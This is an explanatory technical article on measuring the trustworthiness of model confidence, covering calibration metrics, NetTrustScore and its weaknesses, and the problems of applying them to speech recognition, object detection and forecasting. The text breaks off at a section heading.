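# Evaluating trust in speech recognition, object detection and time-series forecasting

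## How trust is measured for an image classifier

Many machine-learning models attach a number to each output, called the model's confidence, which people read as the chance that the output is right. A hospital program might label an X-ray "pneumonia, 0.92". Dictation software can score each word it transcribes, a car's camera system can score each pedestrian it detects, and an electricity forecaster can give a range for tomorrow's demand. Anyone who acts on these outputs needs to know how far to believe the numbers. If a hospital sends only doubtful X-rays to a doctor, the doctor won't see the mistakes the program made with high confidence. Evaluating trust here means checking stated confidence against what turned out to be true, and doesn't cover fairness, privacy or explainability.

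Researchers developed most of the tools for this check on image classifiers, the simplest case, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers in speech recognition, object detection (finding and boxing the objects in a picture) and time-series forecasting (predicting later values of a quantity recorded over time) have mostly adapted these tools.

### Confidence and calibration

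An image classifier with K possible labels computes K raw numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier returns the label with the largest probability p, and that probability is the usual measure of confidence. With three labels and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier returns the first label with confidence 0.67.

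Nothing in the formula makes such answers right 67% of the time. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as perfect when, for every value p, answers with confidence p are right with probability p. No finite test can check this directly, because confidence varies continuously and few answers share exactly the same value. Testers therefore put answers with similar confidence into groups, often called bins, and compare each group's mean confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

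ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − mean confidence|

Ten invented predictions show the arithmetic. A cross marks a wrong answer.

| Group | Confidence of each answer | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 ✗, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 or below | 0.65, 0.62 ✗, 0.60 ✗, 0.58, 0.55 ✗ | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap in any one group, is 0.20. Confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups, so this classifier is overconfident.

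Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that the newer networks they tested were underconfident on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly and had an ECE of 9.4%, while the older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 3.8%.

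ECE is easy to compute but often misread. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists seven weaknesses. The most basic is that a classifier can reach a perfect ECE while ignoring its input. If 60% of cases belong to one class, it can do this by always giving that class a probability of 0.6. Standard ECE also covers only the top label, gives noisy values for groups with few members, and jumps when a tiny change in confidence moves an answer across a group boundary. It shrinks as the test set grows, even when the model's calibration is unchanged, so values from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare. Some testers set the boundaries so that every group holds the same number of answers, which fixes the sparse groups but leaves most of the other problems.

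### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Passing doubtful cases to a human requires discrimination, meaning that wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, whatever the exact values. The most common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The ten predictions above contain six right and four wrong answers, which form 24 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79.

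The precision-recall curve shows how well low confidence identifies errors. Suppose a reviewer checks the five least confident of the ten answers and finds three of the four errors. Precision is then 60% (three of five) and recall is 75% (three of four). Changing how many answers are checked gives the other points on the curve.

A third picture plots the error rate against the share of cases that the classifier answers, as it leaves out the least confident cases first. Answering all ten cases gives 40% errors, the top five 20%, and the top three none. (The literature calls the share answered "coverage", but forecasters and statisticians use that word for the share of true outcomes inside a predicted range.) Gogulapati (2026) reports more realistic values in *ShiftGuard*, for a small network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The network reached 92.92% accuracy, and its softmax confidence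 separated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.923. Gogulapati then used 1,000 separate images to set a threshold on the entropy of the softmax output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the labels, aiming for at most 5% errors. With that threshold, the classifier answered 84.82% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong.

A classifier can discriminate perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it gives five right answers with confidence 0.99 and five wrong ones with confidence 0.90. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, and a threshold at 0.95 would remove all the errors. But mean confidence is 0.945 and accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.445 with all ten answers in one group. The opposite also happens. A classifier that gives 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so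 its confidence is useless for picking out errors.

None of these measures of discrimination is a safe summary on its own. AUROC ignores how often the classifier errs, so a model with 1% errors and a model with 40% errors can have the same value. *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* (2023) relays the criticism that both AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve can mislead when right and wrong answers are not equally numerous, as is normal for a good classifier. The curve of error rate against share answered mixes discrimination with accuracy. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) points out that an ensemble of networks can have a lower curve than a single network merely because it makes fewer mistakes. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*,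 add that the area under this curve gives too much weight to errors made at high confidence. They propose dividing the number of undetected errors by all cases instead of by the answered ones, which changed the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets.

### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule takes in calibration and discrimination at once, and its expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probabilities. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. For a classifier with many labels, the squared differences run over all the labels:

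Brier = average over images of Σ (p_k − y_k)²

Here y_k is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others; some authors also divide by K.

The simpler right-or-wrong version of the Brier score shows why the rule is proper. Suppose an answer is right with probability q and the model gives it confidence p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², whose derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q). The expected score is therefore lowest at p = q, and overstating or understating confidence makes it worse. The log score, −ln(probability given to what happened), has its minimum at the same place but penalizes confident errors more heavily. A wrong answer at confidence 0.99 scores 0.98 under Brier and 4.6 under the log score. At confidence 1, the log score for a wrong answer is infinite, so Lane warns that one mislabelled test image can dominate the total.

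The ten predictions have a Brier score of 0.216. The classifier that always gives a confidence of 0.6 has a worse score, 0.24, although its ECE is zero and the ten predictions have an ECE of 0.15. A Brier score is the sum of a term for miscalibration and a term for the difficulty of the data, minus a term for how far the groups differ in accuracy. The constant classifier has no miscalibration, but it puts every prediction in one group, so the last term doesn't lower its score. Proper scores are hard to game for this reason. A single Brier score doesn't show whether a model's calibration or its discrimination is at fault, so it is best reported with ECE and AUROC.

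### Recalibration

Miscalibration is often easy to correct. Recalibration does not change the trained network. It adjusts the network's confidence with a simple function, fitted on labelled data that the network did not train on.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before softmax. In the three-label example, T = 2 turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51. A T below 1 raises confidence. The fitting step picks the T with the best log score on the held-out data. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order, so the predicted label and the accuracy never change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. They trace the idea to a 1958 calibration test by the statistician David Cox. They also warn that if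 the held-out set is so small that the classifier makes no mistakes on it, the best-fitting temperature is zero, and every confidence goes to 1.

Platt scaling is an older, related method for classifiers with two labels. It replaces the logit z with az + b, where a and b are fitted, and converts the result to a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−(az + b))). Isotonic regression has no fixed formula. It fits a step function that never decreases as confidence rises and is as close as possible, in squared error, to the observed outcomes. On the ten predictions it would map 0.55 to 0, the values from 0.58 to 0.62 to one third, those from 0.65 to 0.88 to two thirds, and everything from 0.90 up to 1. Ten cases are far too few to justify a confidence of 0 or 1, which is the method's weakness on small samples.

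In tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ResNet from 16.53% to 1.26%, while isotonic regression cut it to 4.99%. A more flexible method with thousands of parameters overfitted and raised the ECE to 25.49%. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling gave a similar improvement on ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016, although a version of isotonic regression that preserves accuracy did better. Recalibration works only on data similar to the held-out data used to fit it. When Hekler and colleagues heavily corrupted the ImageNet pictures, temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, another recent network, by 0.034 at the highest severity compared with no recalibration.

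Applying a strictly increasing function such as Platt's (with *a* > 0) to a two-label classifier's scores doesn't change their ranking, so the AUROC stays the same. Improving discrimination requires information beyond those scores.

### The nearest-neighbour trust score

In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) looked for that information in the training data. Their trust score compares a new example with the labelled examples of each class, in two steps.

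The first step cleans up the classes. For each training example, the algorithm measures the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same class (k was 10 in the experiments) and discards a fraction α of the examples with the largest distances, which are likely outliers. The second step takes the new example and computes a ratio:

trust score = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class

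If an image is at distance 2 from the remaining examples of the predicted class and 6 from the closest other class, the score is 3. A score below 1 is a warning, because it means that another class is closer than the predicted one. The score has no upper limit and is not a probability, so calibration does not apply to it and only its ranking of answers can be tested.

The score identified right and wrong answers more precisely than the models' own confidence on five small benchmark datasets, with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression as the classifiers. The advantage mostly disappeared on images. Jiang and colleagues report little or no improvement on high-dimensional data and call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. Gogulapati found a similar result with a cruder measure, the distance to the centre of the predicted class. It reached an AUROC of 0.822, compared with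 0.923 for softmax confidence, and adding it to confidence and entropy made the combination worse. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a high score implies that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier for the data. This guarantee is limited because even the best possible classifier is often wrong where classes overlap.

### Question-answer trust and NetTrustScore

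Jiang's score judges one prediction at a time, before anyone knows the true label. Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, wanted a grade for a whole network, computed on a test set with known answers. They began with a thought experiment about people: we trust someone less for being confidently wrong, and also less for being hesitantly right. Their question-answer trust puts this into a formula. Let C be the network's confidence in its answer to one question:

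Q = C^α if the answer is right
Q = (1 − C)^β if the answer is wrong

The powers α and β set how steeply trust falls in each case. Wong and colleagues set both to 1 and suggest a larger β for uses such as medical diagnosis, where confident errors do harm. With both at 1, a right answer at 0.95 earns 0.95, a wrong answer at 0.88 earns 0.12, and the ten predictions average 0.62. (That average is one minus the mean absolute error, which Lane's review files among the bad metrics.)

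Three summaries build on Q:

- Trust density is the distribution of Q over all the questions that belong to one answer, such as "teapot". Wong and colleagues draw it as a smooth curve, using a Gaussian kernel.
- Trust spectrum is the list of average Q values, one for each possible answer z: T(z) = (1/N) Σ Q over the N questions belonging to z.
- NetTrustScore is the average of the spectrum, weighted by how often each answer occurs: T = Σ P(z) T(z).

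The 2020 paper is imprecise about whether a question "belongs" to the label that the network gave or to the true label. The choice changes the density and the spectrum. It does not change NetTrustScore as long as the weights match the counts, because the sum is then the average of Q over the test set.

Wong and colleagues tried the suite on 2,500 ImageNet images and four networks that were already standard at the time.

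| Network | Share right | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |

The last column can be calculated from the first three columns of numbers. For ResNet-50, right answers contribute 0.756 × 0.887 = 0.671 and wrong answers contribute 0.244 × (1 − 0.565) = 0.106. Their sum, 0.777, matches the published 0.776 up to rounding.

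The four networks rank in the same order by trust score as by accuracy. ResNet-50 comes first even though its wrong answers carry the highest confidence in the table. Calibration would rank the networks differently, because mean confidence across all answers exceeds accuracy by about 5.2 percentage points for ResNet-50, 4.8 for MobileNet-V2 and 7.9 for MobileNet-V1. *Where Does Trust Break Down?* (Hryniowski, Wang and Wong, 2020), a follow-up by the same team, splits the score and shows that ResNet-50 scores lower than MobileNet-V2 on wrong answers alone, averaging 0.435 against 0.507.

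The finer-grained summaries are more useful for finding faults. All four networks had low trust for "screen" and "monitor", two labels that are hard to tell apart, and ResNet-50's density for "screen" had two peaks. The follow-up adds a trust matrix, which gives the average Q for every pair of true and predicted labels. It shows which labels a network confidently confuses, such as "street sign" and "switch" for ResNet-50.

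Later work has gone back to calibration. *Quantifying Calibration Error in Neural Networks through Evidence-Based Theory* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2020 suite as a one-time evaluation that uses only outputs. The paper's own metric is also of this kind, but it takes the groups used for ECE and reports belief, disbelief and uncertainty for each. The uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates, so a group of three answers no longer appears as reliable as a group of three thousand.

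### What the metrics assume

ECE, AUROC, the Brier score and NetTrustScore all assume the same kind of test. The classifier gives a single answer for each image, so the tester can compare one confidence with one outcome. The answers come from a fixed list of classes. Softmax distributes probability over this list, and the trust spectrum shows trust across it. Even if the classifier declines to answer for a doubtful image, the tester still has the image and can count it.

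Measuring trust this way also assumes that an answer is either right or wrong, which doesn't hold even for some classifiers. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, used datasets in which many people had labelled each item, and compared a temperature fitted to single labels with one fitted to the spread of human opinion. Measured against that spread, the single-label temperature gave a worse Brier score in all nine configurations. The score was worse by at most 0.003 for photographs, where people mostly agree, and by 0.045 to 0.134 for judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) finds that the standard recalibration methods assume each item has one correct label.

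Finally, the questions are independent of one another. An average over 2,500 separate photographs rests on 2,500 pieces of evidence, far more than 2,500 consecutive frames of one video would supply. Gogulapati's guarantee on the error rate also requires independent images drawn from one population.

Wong and colleagues named speech recognition, object detection and time-series prediction among the tasks to try next, and each breaks several of the assumptions. A speech recogniser can return more or fewer words than the speaker said, so testers measure its errors by word error rate. A detector can return any number of boxes, and testers use intersection over union to measure how much each box overlaps a real object. The detector attaches no confidence to an object it missed. A forecaster predicts quantities that it will almost never match exactly, and its error at one hour tends to carry over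 into the next.

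## What goes wrong when a classifier's trust score is applied to other tasks

Question-answer trust fails in a different way for each of speech recognition, object detection and forecasting when it is applied in the obvious way, as a few invented cases show. The obvious way is to keep both powers at 1, treat each model output as an answer, and average the scores. An answer then scores its confidence C if it is right and 1 − C if it is wrong.

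### Three small cases

Suppose an engineer says "turn the pump off now" and the recogniser outputs "turn the pump of", with confidences of 0.98, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. The first three words are right and the fourth is wrong, so the trust scores are 0.98, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.10 (1 − 0.90), with a mean of 0.755. The missing word "now" doesn't affect the mean, because the recogniser has no confidence for a word it didn't output.

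The score fails here because it averages over the words the recogniser wrote instead of the words the engineer said. Leaving a word out carries no penalty and can even raise the mean. If the recogniser had dropped "of" as well, the mean would rise to 0.973, although the word error rate would still be 40% (two errors in five words). A tester could count each deleted word as zero, which brings the original mean down to 0.604. But zero is the score for a wrong answer given with complete certainty, and the recogniser gave no confidence for "now". Counting deletions as zero also rewards wrong guesses. If the recogniser had written any wrong word in place of "now" with a confidence of 0.1, that word would score 0.9 and raise the mean to 0.784, although the transcript would be no better.

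An object detector can also miss things, but the bigger problem is that it returns too many boxes. Suppose a street scene contains two pedestrians, and the detector puts a correct box around one with confidence 0.9 and misses the other. It also returns 98 boxes on empty background, each with confidence 0.02. Each background box is wrong, so it scores 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. The mean over all 99 boxes is then 0.98, even though the detector found only half the pedestrians. Without the background boxes, which no driver-assistance system would have acted on, the mean drops to 0.90.

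The score fails here because the detector determines how many answers it gives, and the easy ones dominate the average. If it had missed both pedestrians, the junk boxes alone would average 0.980, slightly more than the 0.979 it gets with the correct box included. Counting the missed pedestrian as zero only lowers the mean over 100 entries to 0.97. The score depends mostly on the software's cut-off for discarding boxes, which has little to do with how justified the detector's confidence is.

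In forecasting, the natural substitute for a single answer is an interval with a stated confidence. Suppose one forecaster predicts with 80% confidence that tomorrow's peak electricity demand will be between 950 and 1,050 megawatts, and another predicts with 99.9% confidence that it will be between 0 and 5,000. If demand peaks at 1,010 megawatts, both intervals contain the outcome. The first forecast scores 0.8 and the second scores 0.999, even though the second interval is too wide for a grid operator to plan with.

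This is not an accident of one lucky day. If an interval with confidence c really does contain the outcome a share c of the time, its expected score is c² + (1 − c)². That is 0.68 for the 80% interval and 0.998 for the 99.9% one. An image classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list and can't make its answer vaguer to be surer of it. A forecaster can, and question-answer trust has no term for width. (Forecasters have other scores that do penalise wide intervals.)

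### Why the score favours overconfidence

The formula also has a flaw that affects ordinary classifiers. Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence C. The expected trust is

E = pC + (1 − p)(1 − C) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)C

The expected score is a straight line in C, so it has no peak at C = p. The best confidence to state is 1 when p is above 0.5 and the lowest available when p is below 0.5. At p = 0.5, every confidence has the same expected score.

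When a prediction has probability p = 0.7 of being correct, the expected trust score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.70 at a confidence of 1. The Brier score, for which lower is better, reverses this ranking, with expected values of 0.21 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 at a confidence of 1.

Changing the powers doesn't fix this. With general powers the expected trust is pC^α + (1 − p)(1 − C)^β. For the score to be proper, this expression has to peak at C = p for every p between 0 and 1, so its derivative with respect to C must be zero there. Setting the derivative to zero and putting p in place of C gives

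αp^α = β(1 − p)^β

As p goes from 0 to 1, the left side rises from 0 to α and the right side falls from β to 0, so they are equal at exactly one value of p. Whatever fixed positive powers the tester chooses, stating the true probability can therefore be the best policy for at most one value of p. The score is not proper, because that would require stating the true probability to be the best policy for every value of p.

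Raising β for medical uses, as Wong and colleagues suggest, backfires because it only lowers the scores of wrong answers given with some doubt. A wrong answer given with full confidence scores zero whatever β is. With α = 1 and p = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 2 lowers the expected score for stating a confidence of 0.7 from 0.58 to 0.517, while the expected score for stating 1 stays at 0.70.

Powers below 1 do better. With both at 0.5, the best confidence to state when p is 0.7 is about 0.84, and with both at 0.1 it is about 0.72. As the powers shrink towards zero, the best stated confidence approaches p, but all the scores move close to 1. Rescaling them to spread them out again gives the log score. A simpler fix is to drop the powers and score a right answer 1 − (1 − C)² and a wrong one 1 − C², which is one minus the Brier score. This score still runs from 0 to 1, and with p = 0.7 its expected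 value is 0.79 for stating 0.7 and 0.70 for stating 1.

### A defence of the score

The best defense of question-answer trust is that Wong and colleagues proposed it for evaluating networks, not for training them. They wanted a number that is simple to compute and that people can interpret, mainly to compare finished networks and shortlist some for closer study. They also wanted to recompute it regularly on a network in use, to notice when changing data had made the network less trustworthy. A fixed network does not adjust its confidence to raise its score. A crude average may well be good enough to spot a sudden drop or to separate candidates of very different quality. The 2020 paper calls its own metrics "by no means perfect".

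This is a fair defence, but an improper score can also rank fixed models wrongly. The ten predictions used earlier to illustrate calibration are an example. In the table, the recalibrated version replaces each confidence with the share of correct answers in its group (0.8 for the top five, 0.4 for the rest). The inflated version raises the top five to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The answers are the same in all three versions.

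| Version | ECE | Brier score | Mean question-answer trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated | 0 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Original | 0.15 | 0.216 | 0.620 |
| Inflated | 0.20 | 0.235 | 0.646 |

Lower values are better for ECE and the Brier score, while higher values are better for NetTrustScore, so NetTrustScore ranks these three in the opposite order from the other two metrics. A team that used it to choose among them would deploy the most overconfident one.

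Some researchers have also tried to maximise the score. *Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models* (Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that picks out suspicious predictions, asks a person to label them and retrains the classifier. The paper's formal description uses NetTrustScore as the system's long-term reward. Accuracy and trust both improved in tests on corrupted pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Retraining on fresh human labels probably limits the harm from maximising the score. However, the system accepts every prediction with confidence above 0.95 as trustworthy, so a classifier that grew more confident would send fewer of its mistakes to the person.

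### Published uses of NetTrustScore

The Next Web's *These new metrics help grade AI models’ trustworthiness* (2020) reported that the metrics applied only to classification and that the researchers would extend them to other tasks. Six years later, searches of preprints, the medical literature and the web found no NetTrustScore for detected boxes or forecasts, and a search of preprints found none for transcripts.

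The published uses of the score are in classification. *Insights into Fairness through Trust* (2020) applies the suite to a network that predicts whether a customer will default on a payment. *A deep learning model for burn depth classification using ultrasound imaging* (2022) applies it to classes of burn. TrustPy, a 2025 Python package that computes the score, also accepts only classification results. In the examples on ecosyste.ms' *trustpy-tools* page, the user supplies a list of true labels and a table with one row of class probabilities per case, so a word that a speech recognizer deleted or a pedestrian that an object detector missed would have no row.

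The nearest thing to an extension comes from surgical training. In *Video-based Formative and Summative Assessment of Surgical Tasks using Deep Learning*, Yanik, Kruger and colleagues (2022) graded videos of medical students cutting a circle out of gauze with keyhole instruments. A detector located the scissors and the grasper in each frame, and a classifier used the time series of their box centres to predict a pass or a fail. Yanik and colleagues calculated trust only for this final label, and it was 0.926 for passes and 0.868 for fails. They evaluated the detector separately by average precision, a standard accuracy measure for detectors. When the detector missed a tool, they filled the gap with the average of the positions before and after, and the trust score does not count these misses separately. A second version of the model predicted the numerical exam score, for which they reported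 a correlation with the true scores but no trust score.

Even on classification, a network can have a high NetTrustScore without its confidence distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If it gives every answer a confidence of 1, its score equals its accuracy, because right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. *SolderNet* (2022), on the inspection of solder joints in electronics, lists one network with 86.6% accuracy and a NetTrustScore of 0.864. If that score weights the classes by how often they occur, the network would have scored slightly higher, 0.866, by giving every answer a confidence of 1.

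Two studies of intubation training (inserting a breathing tube, here into a manikin) show how the score can make confidence look like reliability. Both assign a single label, such as "successful", to a whole video. In *Deep Learning for Video-Based Assessment of Endotracheal Intubation Skills*, Ainam, Yanik and colleagues (2024) treat a two-class model as more reliable the farther its probabilities are from 0.5, so more extreme probabilities always count as an improvement. When their model misjudged whether an attempt had succeeded, its trust score was below 0.2, so its wrong answers had an average confidence above 0.8. They took this as a sign that the model needed more data.

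In the later study, *Airway Skill Assessment with Spatiotemporal Attention Mechanisms Using Human Gaze*, Ainam, Rahul and colleagues (2025) used 454 recordings from head-mounted cameras and found that adding data on where the trainee was looking raised the trust score for successful attempts from 0.741 to 0.906. They say that a model needs a score above 0.8 for clinicians to trust it. But a model that is certain of every answer exceeds 0.8 with just over 80% accuracy, while a calibrated model that gives every answer the same confidence needs about 89%, because its score at accuracy p is p² + (1 − p)². A fixed threshold is therefore easier to reach for the model that is always certain, even though its confidence carries no information.

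### What an extension has to settle

Before computing a trust score for speech, detection or forecasting, a tester has to choose what counts as one answer. The pump transcript scores 0.755 if each of its four words is a separate answer. If the whole sentence is one answer, and the tester multiplies the word confidences to get a sentence confidence of 0.83, the transcript is wrong and scores 0.17. A forecast for the next 24 hours could likewise count as one answer or 24.

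The tester needs a rule for what counts as correct. A speech recogniser that writes "of" for "off" gets the word wrong but most of the letters right. A detector's box can cover most of a pedestrian but cut off the feet, and a forecast can miss by one megawatt. The rule also determines what the confidence score should measure. Wong and colleagues noted that other confidence measures could replace softmax, but outside classification there may be no single obvious candidate. A recogniser may build one word from several tokens, each with its own probability. A detector's score may describe what an object is but not where it is, and the 80% on a forecast interval is often a level the user requested.

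Average question-answer trust is a poor summary statistic even when everything else about the evaluation is settled, because it is biased towards certainty. A proper scoring rule, reported with ECE and AUROC, avoids this bias.

The hardest choice is how to score missing outputs. If the tester ignores them, a model can improve its score by producing fewer outputs, and if the tester assigns them zero confidence, the score includes values the model never produced. Reporting the share of missed words or objects next to the trust score avoids both problems, but one model can then be better than another on one measure and worse on the other.

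## Deciding which outputs count as correct

ECE, AUROC, the Brier score and question-answer trust all compare a model's confidence in an output with a judgment of whether that output was correct. For an image classifier, this judgment only requires comparing the predicted label with the reference label. Judging a transcript or a set of bounding boxes requires a procedure with thresholds and tie-breaking rules that someone has to choose. Different choices give different trust scores, even if the model and its confidences stay the same.

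### Aligning words

To score a speech recognizer's output, a tester first aligns it with a reference transcript, usually one that a person wrote or checked. The tester does this because the fourth word of the output may correspond to the third word the speaker said. The standard method finds the edit distance, the smallest number of one-word changes that turn the reference into the output. The possible changes are substitutions, which replace a spoken word with a different one; deletions, which leave a spoken word out; and insertions, which add a word nobody said.

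Suppose an engineer says "shut the valve now" and the recogniser outputs "shut the the valve". The algorithm fills in a grid with the reference words down the side and the output words across the top. Each cell holds the edit distance between the reference up to that row and the output up to that column.

| | (start) | shut | the | the | valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
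| shut | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| the | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| valve | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| now | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The top row counts insertions and the left column counts deletions. Every other cell takes the lowest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1 (a deletion), the cell to the left plus 1 (an insertion), or the cell diagonally up and to the left, plus 1 if the two words differ (a substitution) and plus 0 if they match. The bottom-right cell gives the total, two errors. The word error rate (WER) divides the substitutions S, deletions D and insertions I by the N words of the reference:

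WER = (S + D + I) / N = 2/4 = 50%

The algorithm finds which words are wrong by tracing its steps back from the bottom-right corner, and in this grid it can take more than one path. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) points out that different mixes of errors can give the same minimal WER. Here, three alignments tie. The table shows the score for each, assuming the recogniser gave its four words confidences of 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90.

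| Alignment | Output words marked wrong | Share right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "the" inserted, "now" deleted | second "the" | 75% | 0.043 |
| First "the" inserted, "now" deleted | first "the" | 75% | 0.318 |
| "valve" became "the", "now" became "valve" | second "the", "valve" | 50% | 0.243 |

The tied alignments all have a WER of 50%, but their Brier scores vary by a factor of seven, so the choice of alignment matters when testing word confidence. Recording when each word was spoken would rule out the last alignment, which marks "valve" as wrong although the engineer said it.

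Testers usually normalise the recogniser's output and the reference before aligning them. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025), a study of clinical speech in Indian languages, lowercases the text, removes punctuation and standardises numbers. If a recogniser writes "take twenty milligrams" and the reference is "Take 20 milligrams.", every word counts as wrong before these steps and right after them. If each word had a confidence of 0.9, normalising would lower the ECE for this sentence from 0.9 to 0.1. Normalisation can also hide real mistakes. For example, removing apostrophes turns "we're" into "were", so confusing the two no longer counts as an error.

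### Judging by meaning

A looser rule accepts any output that means the same as the reference. For example, the audio caption "water flowing" shares no words with the reference "liquid pouring", but few people would call it wrong. Dunker, Menta and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Confidence Calibration for Automated Audio Captioning*, tried this rule on audio captioning, a task close to speech recognition. Their model, built on the speech recogniser Whisper, describes a recording of everyday sounds in one sentence, and a small added network gives the description a confidence. They scored the same captions under three rules.

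| A caption is correct if | ECE |
|---|---|
| its word sequences overlap enough with a reference (BLEU-4 above 0.25) | 0.504 |
| a sentence-comparison model rates its similarity at 0.6 or more (FENSE) | 0.133 |
| a model trained on paired sounds and texts rates its similarity at 0.6 or more (CLAP) | 0.071 |

Dunker and colleagues conclude that meaning is a better basis for calibration than word overlap, but I would not take the lowest ECE in the table as proof that a rule is the best one.

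The captions' mean confidence was 0.636, while 50.4% passed the FENSE rule and 69.5% passed the CLAP rule. Most of each ECE is therefore the difference between 0.636 and the pass rate, which depends on a 0.6 cut-off that Dunker and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. They also trained the confidence network on a score for meaning, which favours the rules based on meaning. The paper's headline improvement, from an ECE of 0.488 to 0.071, arises instead because the baseline gives every caption a confidence of 1, so its ECE equals its error rate.

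### Matching boxes to objects

For an object detector, the tester has to decide how much the predicted box must overlap the true box to count as correct. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 10 by 10 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but two pixels to the right, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. This detection counts as correct at the common threshold of 0.5 but not at the stricter 0.75.

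Several boxes can overlap the same object, so testers match boxes to objects one to one. They usually go through the boxes from most to least confident, matching each to the unmatched object of its class that it overlaps most. In the standard terms, which *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also uses, a matched box is a true positive, an unmatched box is a false positive, and an object without a box is a false negative. A duplicate box is a false positive even if it fits the object well. Whether a box is correct can therefore depend on the detector's other boxes, which never happens with a classifier's labels.

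Suppose a street scene contains three pedestrians and the detector returns four boxes.

| Confidence | Best overlap | Verdict at IoU 0.5 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | pedestrian A, 0.80 | right | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 0.90 | pedestrian A, 0.72 | wrong (duplicate) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.70 | pedestrian B, 0.60 | right | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.40 | background, 0 | wrong | 2/4 | 2/3 |

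Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects found. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where each recall level takes the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one. Precision is 1 over the first third of the recall range, 2/3 over the second, and 0 over the last because no box finds pedestrian C. AP is therefore (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3 = 0.56. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, the box on pedestrian B no longer counts as correct and AP falls to 0.33. Researchers often average AP over all classes and over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and call the result mAP.

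Average precision (AP) uses confidence only to sort the boxes, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged. Calibration depends on the confidence values themselves and on the overlap threshold for counting a box as correct. The four boxes have a mean confidence of 0.74. Half of them are correct at a threshold of 0.5 and a quarter at 0.75, so the detector is overconfident by 0.24 at the first threshold and by 0.49 at the second.

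### People a few pixels wide

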